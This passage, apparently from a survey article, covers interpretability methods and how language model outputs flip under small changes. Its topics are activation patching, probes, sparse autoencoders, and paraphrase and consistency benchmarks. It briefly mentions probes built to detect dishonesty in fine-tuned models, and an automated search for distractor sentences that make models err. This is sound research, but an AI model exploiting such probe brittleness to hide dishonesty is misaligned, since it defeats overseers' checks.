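The regions also seem to be much larger than those in which a piecewise linear network is exactly linear. While the output crossed one boundary, hundreds or thousands of internal gates in the last layer switched sign. So crossing from one linear region into another happens far too often to explain why an answer flips.

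The boundaries may follow the most likely next word more than the meaning of the prompt, as one might expect in a network that learned by predicting the next word. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the boundaries follow differences in meaning, because three pairs of similar prompts gave nearly straight lines and three dissimilar pairs gave jumps. But their examples fit the next-word explanation at least as well. They count "to call her" and "to call him" as dissimilar, although the meanings are close and the difference is in the most likely continuation, which is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". They count "flipped through pages of" and "flipped through pages in" as similar, although "of" and "in" play different roles. Testing prompts with the same meaning but different likely next words would help to separate the two explanations.

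Janiak and colleagues also divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line could represent a small total change in the output or a large one. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

Plateaus around ordinary activations suggest that moving an activation modestly towards another prompt's activation usually changes the output little. They don't show that a network is robust, because an attacker wouldn't move straight towards another prompt's activation, and the nearest boundary may lie in a direction that no pair of ordinary prompts would reveal.

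### Patches that open an unused route

Replacing a whole component is a blunt test, since a feature may occupy only one direction within it. Researchers therefore also patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1, leaving the rest of the activation alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Researchers often use gradient descent to find the direction $v$ along which patching best produces the desired answer. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use $v$ to carry the information.

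Their smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is always $x$. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always 0. If we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two, the activations become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to have found where the network stores its input, but it left the third activation unchanged, and that is the one that normally carries the input to the output.

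For a realistic case, they used GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. If a sentence mentions that Mary and John went to the store and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research found that components in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later components use this signal to copy the other name. Changing the opening to "John and Mary" reverses the position signal, but the answer is still "Mary". Copying only that signal from one sentence to the other should therefore produce "John", which is the wrong answer for both sentences.

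| What Makelov and colleagues patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction found among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

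The preference is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, so a reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Patching all the neurons in layer 8 slightly helped the right answer, yet patching one direction among them removed almost half the preference for it. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the possible directions have no effect on anything later. As in the small network, the search had combined a direction that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but hardly varies. Removing the ineffective part of the direction in the residual stream weakened its effect only a little, and the researchers consider that direction a genuine carrier of the signal.

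They found the same problem in factual recall. A minimal edit to one layer's weights can change the city a model gives for a landmark even if that layer didn't store the original fact, because the edit creates a new route to the answer. This may explain why editing doesn't work best in the places where researchers locate facts.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which some of them had developed. They argue that these results reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and that calling them illusions is a mistake. Ordinary activations almost always vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a good explanation can include such a direction.

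To show this, they apply the test from the third row of the table to the small network's third activation, which truly carries the input. After removing the part that can't affect the output, they get 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the true carrier. However, their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling and fails without it, giving 2.6. So with or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the true carrier from the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because a rotation of the three activations exchanges the roles of the two directions.

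The dispute therefore depends on GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard its 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything, and contrast it with rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. They seem right that the effect is large enough to matter, but its size doesn't show that GPT-2 uses this direction in ordinary runs. The failed patch of the whole layer is evidence that it doesn't, unless two signals within the layer normally cancel.

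A direction found by optimising for a changed answer is much like an adversarial perturbation inside the network. Finding one proves that the network can be pushed to that answer, but not that the network uses the direction without the intervention. The evidence for a mechanism is stronger if replacing the whole component has the same effect and the patched activations stay within the range that ordinary inputs produce.

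### Local explanations and complete ones

The successful examples each concern one narrow behaviour, but Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for a full account of a network's mechanisms in terms of understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey acknowledges that a full account has proved difficult. Other reasons for the change included newer models' greater ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and a growing need to find out why models had behaved badly in particular incidents.

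Researchers don't need a complete account of a network to attribute a flip to a mechanism. Arora and colleagues could test their agreement circuit without knowing what most of Llama's other neurons do. But the less researchers know about the rest of a network, the harder it is to rule out backup components or unused routes like the one in GPT-2.

Anthropic's team has had more success translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Comparing descriptions before and after a flip could suggest what changed. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so researchers would still have to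 test the suggestion by patching or predicting new flips.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Not everyone agrees that the larger goal is out of reach. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match a network's behaviour more rigorously, and Cammarata is optimistic because individual neurons now look easier to understand. Casper's view of adversarial examples is less encouraging, because if networks rely on predictive patterns that mean nothing to people, even a correct account of the mechanism may contain parts nobody can describe in familiar terms.

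## What probes find when the output changes

When a network's output flips from right to wrong, researchers can check whether the activations still contain the information needed for the right answer. They usually do this with a linear probe, which doesn't require tracing the whole mechanism. But probes can be brittle too, so a change in a probe's result may come from the network or from the probe.

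### Training and scoring a probe

To find out whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect statements labelled true ($z = 1$) or false ($z = 0$) and run the model on each.
2. Store the activations $h$ from one layer at one token, often the last.
3. Find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that bring $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ close to the labels, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

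$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the sample.

4. Score the probe on statements it wasn't trained on. All wordings of one question should stay on the same side of this split, or the probe can succeed by recognising the question.

The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher $p$ than a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

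The AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the statements, so it can stay the same while individual classifications change. For example, if a new wording lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but statements just above the cut-off switch from "true" to "false".

### Four possible results

When a researcher slightly alters an input without changing the correct answer, this may change the network's output, the probe's prediction, both, or neither.

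| Output | Probe | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The change affected neither the information nor its use | Both depend on a surface cue that this change left alone |
| Flips | Holds | The information survived, but a later step failed to use it | The probe reads something the network never uses |
| Holds | Flips | The probe is the brittle part | The information was damaged, but the network had another route to the answer |
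| Flips | Flips | The information was lost before the probed layer | The information moved to another direction or another token |

A change to the activations can flip the network's output without flipping a probe, or the reverse, because the probe uses whatever predicts the label, whereas the network may use only part of it. Suppose true statements give the activations (1, 1) and false ones give (−1, −1). The probe uses the sign of the sum, but the network's answer depends only on the sign of the second number. Changing (1, 1) to (1, −0.5) flips the output, but the probe's result stays the same because the sum is still positive. Changing (1, 1) to (−1.5, 1) makes the sum negative, which flips the probe but leaves the output unchanged.

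A researcher can also run the original probe on changed inputs to test whether the same direction still encodes the information, and train a new probe on those inputs to test whether any direction does. If the original probe fails and the new one succeeds, the information is still present but encoded in a different direction.

### Does the probe learn the task by itself?

A flexible enough probe can learn almost anything from a network that merely passes on its input. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They called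 the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer looks equally good on part-of-speech accuracy alone (97.3%), but it got 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gave 96.6% accuracy, slightly lower than the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points.

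Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word one fixed label, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal probe for such a task just memorises the labels, so the task is too unlike real language to be a fair comparison. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method looked the least selective because it scored 74.5% on random labels, but another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite.

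The best control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests before the model starts writing it. The probe's AUC is 0.881, but prompt length alone gives 0.657, so part of the signal could be length. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. To account for this, the control shuffles the labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

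A third comparison uses a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. If a probe works equally well on this network, its success on the trained network is not evidence of learning.

### Does the network use what the probe finds?

None of these controls shows that the network uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing information from BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier for a grammatical property on BERT's activations, deleted the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

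| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, intact | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
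| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A probe could find where phrases start, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm caused by removing the property. A stable probe for phrase starts would therefore do little to explain why BERT's word predictions flip.

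The last row shows a limit of the method. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly all the information, whichever directions are removed. The table also covers only removal from the final activations, and Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

### Right information, wrong answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. Most earlier studies had probed the last token of the response or the prompt, but Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUCs for trivia questions, a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns,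 and mathematics.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, lowest logit in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowest logit in the answer | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probe at the last token | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
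| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probe at the answer | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

These scores don't yet show that the activations identify the right answer, because a probe could do well just by detecting hard questions. On TriviaQA, a probe on Mistral reached 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had answered.

A second experiment rules out that explanation. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. All 30 answer the same question, so its difficulty can't help the probe choose between them. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. It rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, or where right and wrong answers were about equally common. These larger gains are inflated because the groups include questions selected for the model's errors, where any other way of choosing is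 likely to do better. The overall gain isn't affected by this selection.

So a probe can find the right answer in the activations even when the model seldom gives it. But probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than the model's own logits, except between tasks that need similar skills, so the result doesn't show that the activations contain a general marker of truth.

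The sampled answers vary without any change to the question, whereas Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, studied flips caused by the input's format. When the word "apple" appeared ten times separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. With commas instead of spaces, both answered 10. Probes could read the count from the activations even when the answer was wrong. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, they scored above 0.99 in early and middle layers of the Llama model and 0.93 in the last layer.

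Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to a single late block of neurons in each model that overwrites the correct count. Llama-3.2-3B fits this account well. Its leading number was 10, the correct count, after layers 24 and 25, and the block in layer 26 changed it to 14. The other two models that failed fit less well because the leading number was already wrong before the decisive block. It was 12 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

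The probe result can also be explained more simply, since the probe may have detected the prompt's length instead of the number of repeated words. Each set of probe prompts used one template and between 3 and 15 repeated words, so every extra "apple" made the prompt one token longer. Mixing other words into the list would separate the count from the length, and the models did worse on such lists. Given nine apples and one banana, separated by spaces, all five models gave the wrong count, including the two that had counted ten apples correctly. Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list.

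### Truth probes on unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the information itself survives when statements look unusual. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation and the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a probe tied to the original wording couldn't explain a failure. To measure how unfamiliar a text was to a model, they used perplexity,

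$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right),$$

which is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens $u_i$ that actually come next.

On simple statements about cities, animals and similar topics, probes of Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. The AUC also fell on three harder datasets and in most of the ten models, though hardly at all in Gemma-3 4B. It fell about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in a standard test. The model's own true-or-false judgements worsened faster than the probes' did. Haller and colleagues conclude that brittle knowledge representations probably contribute to brittle answers.

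The rates of decline are hard to compare. For the same model, type of probe and dataset (the exam questions of MMLU), the reported slope is −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. The kinds of change also differ. Heavy typos can make a statement unreadable for anyone, in which case losing the information isn't a sign of brittleness. Yoda's word order changes which word comes last, and the probes read the last token. Orgad and colleagues' results show how much the choice of token matters, so some of the information may have moved to other tokens.

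Negation gave a different result. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes fail on negated statements, but probes trained on negated statements worked as well as before. So the information was still present, and the earlier failures came from brittle probes.

The probes in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) look like another such case. They were meant to detect dishonesty in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. In five models, the AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones, and changing a few words was enough to cause the drop. A new probe trained on the reworded questions would show whether the information was still there. By contrast, a probe in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) lost only 7.2% when a phrase such as "To be precise" was added before the same answer,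 but this doesn't show that the probe would hold up under larger changes.

How activations move under rewording helps explain why fixed probes fail. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, put 4,411 factual and mathematical questions to 16 models in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages. More than 93% of the activations' movement, measured as squared distance, was common to all questions, and a single shift, rotation and rescaling for each kind of change could undo this shared part. Such a rotation can make a fixed probe fail without destroying any information.

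They then measured how far each question's activations still moved after this correction. The stability score is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the remaining movement divided by the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first answered correctly, the more stable ones stayed correct 83.8% of the time under a new kind of change, and the less stable ones 66.3% of the time.

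Movement in the activations is only weakly linked to individual flips. Adding the remaining movement to a predictor that already used the model, the type of question and the kind of change improved its AUC by only 0.012. A model can also answer correctly after a large movement. Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.407 on factual questions, meaning that rewording typically moved the activations further than switching to a different fact would, yet it answered 81% of them correctly. Distance counts every direction in the activations equally, including those that don't affect the answer.

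Shi and colleagues also copied activations from the original question into runs on the changed one. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% for activations from a different question. This is good evidence that late activations carry the answer, but they may carry little more than the choice of the next word. At 40–50% of the network's depth, where finding stable knowledge would be more interesting, the rates were 38% for activations from the original question and 36% for those from a different one.

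### Sparse autoencoders under small changes

Comparing a sparse autoencoder's active features before and after the output flips works only if the list of active features stays stable when nothing important has changed. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by searching for a single token to replace or add. In Gemma2-9B, a one-token change reduced the overlap with the original list to roughly 20–30%. A different search nearly doubled the overlap with the list for an unrelated text.

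To check whether the model's own activations had changed as much, they trained linear probes for four broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed at most 4.5 percentage points more examples than before, and usually far fewer:

| Model | Harmful request | Business news | Positive review | Art or humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | +2.3 | +1.8 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
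| Gemma2-9B | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders are fragile while the model stays largely stable. The probes support this only for broad topics. Some of the texts had just five to ten tokens, so replacing one token could change a headline's meaning considerably even if its topic was still business. An accurate list of features should then change too.

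Their test with ordinary synonyms avoids most of this problem. Replacing one word with a synonym still removed about 30% of the overlap in all five autoencoders, but it never switched on or off any of the individually tracked features, which were those with the highest or lowest activations. The changes therefore seem to be among weakly active features near the cut-off, which the overlap measure counts as much as the strongest ones. A researcher comparing two runs should weight features by activation, and should first measure how much the list changes under synonyms that leave the output unchanged. The same check would help interpret Gorton and Lewis's finding that attacks on ResNet-18 activate many more features.

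### Interpretable features from random networks

Even a stable list of features may not describe anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples and then use the description to judge which marked words in other examples activated it. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions scored noticeably lower only in small models.

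The scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the input) with new random numbers every time the word occurred. So the features of a random network probably look meaningful because the network preserves the identity of words. A feature that responds only to "lamp" is easy to describe, and a network can have one without any training.

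If changing "couch" to "lamp" in a minimal pair flips an answer, a "lamp" feature will become active in a random network too, so finding it doesn't explain the flip. Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separates trained networks from random ones. Features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few.

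Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. Their most successful version started with random feature directions and kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above. It scored nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and equally well on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

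These directions aren't really random, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that point, which is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Freezing the directions completely lowered the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Detecting a concept from one feature still worked as well as before, which makes that test the least informative. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

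Artificial data gave a more direct test because the true features were known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If real networks are similar, an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well and still miss the rare feature that flipped the output.

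### When a stable probe shows that a flip is superficial

A flip is superficial in the relevant sense if the information needed for the right answer survives and some later step stops it from determining the output. The flip that Sandoval reported, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compares 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in one layout and wrongly in another, would be a good test case. A convincing test would have four parts:

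1. Train a probe for the larger number in the layout that works, and test it without retraining on new pairs of numbers in the layout that fails.
2. Include pairs for which shortcuts, such as choosing the number with more digits, give the wrong answer. Compare the probe with one trained on a random network.
3. Remove the probe's direction in the layout that works. If the model still answers correctly, it wasn't relying on that direction, and the probe's stability says nothing about the flip.
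4. In the layout that fails, find a later component that turns the right answer into the wrong one, and show that disabling it restores the right answer.

Venkatesh's account of Llama-3.2-3B comes closest to this, since the model's leading answer is correct until a late block changes it. Orgad and colleagues have stronger evidence that the information is present, because their comparison of answers to the same question rules out more shortcuts, but they didn't identify the step that fails.

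If the output stays the same and the old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the changed inputs works at the same layer and token, the problem is probably the old probe. If the new probe also fails, the researcher should try other tokens and layers before concluding that the information is gone. Haller and colleagues report results that make a real loss of information plausible for typos, translations and unusual word order, but they searched only the last token.

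## Reworded questions and near-duplicate test items in language models

Probes and patching require a model's activations, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models. Anyone who can send questions to a model can still look for output flips by asking nearly the same question twice and comparing the answers. To interpret a flip, a researcher must know what stayed the same between the two questions and how often the answer changes when the identical question is repeated.

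### What each test holds fixed

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording | The meaning and the correct answer | The new wording may mean something slightly different |
| Format | Layout, labels or the order of the options | The content of the question | The scoring program may miss a right answer in an unusual layout |
| Distractor | One added irrelevant sentence | The steps needed and the correct answer | The sentence may seem relevant to people too |
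| Swapped names | People, places or objects | The numbers, the steps and the correct answer | Rare names may be harder to process |
| Swapped numbers | The numbers and the correct answer | The steps needed | The new arithmetic may be harder |
| Contrast set | One detail and the correct answer | Almost everything else | The edited question may be harder |

When a test changes the numbers in a question, the correct answer should change too, so researchers check whether a model that answered the original correctly gets the new version wrong. In a contrast set, where small edits usually change the correct answer, the typical failure is excessive invariance, meaning that the model keeps its original answer when it should change it. Paraphrase tests can't detect this failure because rewording a question leaves the correct answer the same, so a researcher needs both kinds of test.

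### Ruling out chance

Most chatbots draw each token at random using the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose one wording leads to answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, and another wording leads to it with probability $q_a$. The flip rate between the wordings, minus the average flip rate when each wording is repeated, is

$$\Big(1-\sum_a p_a q_a\Big)-\frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(1-\sum_a p_a^2\Big)+\Big(1-\sum_a q_a^2\Big)\Big]=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2.$$

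This excess is zero only if each answer is as likely with one wording as with the other. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time with one wording and 70% with the other, and always make the same mistake when it's wrong. One run of each wording then gives different answers 34% of the time. But two runs of the same wording also disagree 30% of the time, averaged over the two wordings, so the rewording accounts for only 4 of the 34 percentage points.

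Researchers can remove the randomness from sampling by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. But this makes near-ties look decisive. If rewording a two-choice question lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49%, the output switches from right to wrong on every run, even though the model's probabilities have hardly changed.

Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical answers, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. The logits then differ in their last digits, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied, and one different token early in a response can lead to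 a different final answer. Running each wording several times under the same conditions measures the combined variation from rounding and any random sampling.

A handful of repeats isn't enough to show that wording affects a model's accuracy on a single question. Suppose a model is right 10 times out of 10 with one wording and 6 out of 10 with the other. If the wording made no difference, all four mistakes would still fall under the same wording about 9% of the time. Someone who tests hundreds of question pairs will see many such differences by chance.

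Chance errors also add up when a test requires repeated success. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right five times in a row with probability $0.97^5$, or about 86%.

### Right sixteen times in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

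The best five of the 18 models tested gave the right answer 96–98% of the time on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the main measure of consistency. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly four times, which makes 16 correct answers in all. The 85.8% average is therefore close to the five-in-a-row figure only by coincidence. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the families. The leading models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

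Faisal gives both scores for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on 97.8% of single tries and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors were independent, it would have passed 70%. The 16 answers for a family contain 0.35 errors on average (2.2% of 16), but only 7.6% of families have any errors. Those families therefore average 4.6 errors each, compared with 1.2 if errors were independent. Astra apparently answers most families correctly every time and has trouble with roughly one in thirteen, a pattern that specific weaknesses explain better than random slips do. Chance still matters within the weak families, because all five leading models reached 100% when one success in four tries counted as a pass.

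These totals don't show how much the wording matters. Astra could fail all four versions of a question some of the time, or one version most of the time, and get the same score. To tell these cases apart, we'd have to compare how often results flip between versions with how often they flip between repeats of one version, as in the formula above.

The scores also depend on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models presumably do better on easy questions that weren't selected this way. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. Comparing the consistency of people and models would require people to answer the same questions many times.

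Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, divides these further, with 31% of all wrong answers coming from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Images accompany 58% of the questions, so these figures imply that a question with an image produced at least about twice as many errors as one without. Letting models reason for longer before answering also helped much less with images than with text. Perhaps a model can return to the words of a question as it reasons, but has no correct version of an image it has encoded wrongly. Probes on the image activations could test this.

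### Prompt formats and irrelevant sentences

Earlier models changed their answers much more often, and in response to more trivial edits. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as separators, spacing and capital letters in prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

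That figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical format change matters. The gap between the best and worst format also grows with the number of formats tried, even if format has no effect on accuracy. Suppose ten formats all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 100 separate questions. The best will beat the worst by about 12 points on average. Chance could therefore explain a gap of 10 points, but a gap of 76 is far too large.

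Other researchers added sentences to mathematics problems. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) explains that its irrelevant variables leave the solution unchanged, so accuracy before and after adding them is directly comparable. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes several kinds of addition, including about 20 short passages written to mislead a model and appended to school mathematics questions.

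Rajeev and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, reported that a model was more than twice as likely to get a problem wrong when they added a remark about how much cats sleep. That can be a small change in absolute terms, since a model that gets 2% of problems wrong still gets 96% right after its error rate doubles. The added sentences look like something a user might type, but Rajeev and colleagues found them through an automated search for text that made DeepSeek V3 answer incorrectly. The sentences also worked on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, but R1 was developed from the same base model as V3, so this is weaker evidence of a widely shared pattern than transfer between unrelated models would be.

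### New names and numbers in old questions

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems, with 1,319 reserved for testing. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions. They also made a version with an added clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows average accuracy for five of their 25 models:

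| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, and we can use this variation to estimate a flip rate, which is how often a model gets one version of a question right and another wrong. If a model gets a random version of question $i$ right with probability $p_i$, the number of right answers on a test has variance $s^2=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. Two random versions of that question have different outcomes with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which averages $2s^2/100$ over the 100 questions. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 2.99 points,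 which gives a flip rate of about 18%, compared with 7% for GPT-4o.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used greedy decoding for these two models, so random sampling doesn't explain the flips. They couldn't use it for o1-mini and o1-preview, which gave varying responses even to identical prompts, so part of the variation in those models' scores is chance.

### The dispute over the statistics

It is harder to establish whether accuracy really falls when the names and numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average of the 50 new scores with the score on the original questions, using a test that treats the original score as exact. By this test, GPT-4o-mini's drop from 95.0% to 91.7% is more than 11 standard errors. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) object that the original score is also an estimate, based on only 100 questions.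 When we allow for this, the drop is 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with these assumptions, but concede that their results wouldn't be statistically significant under them.
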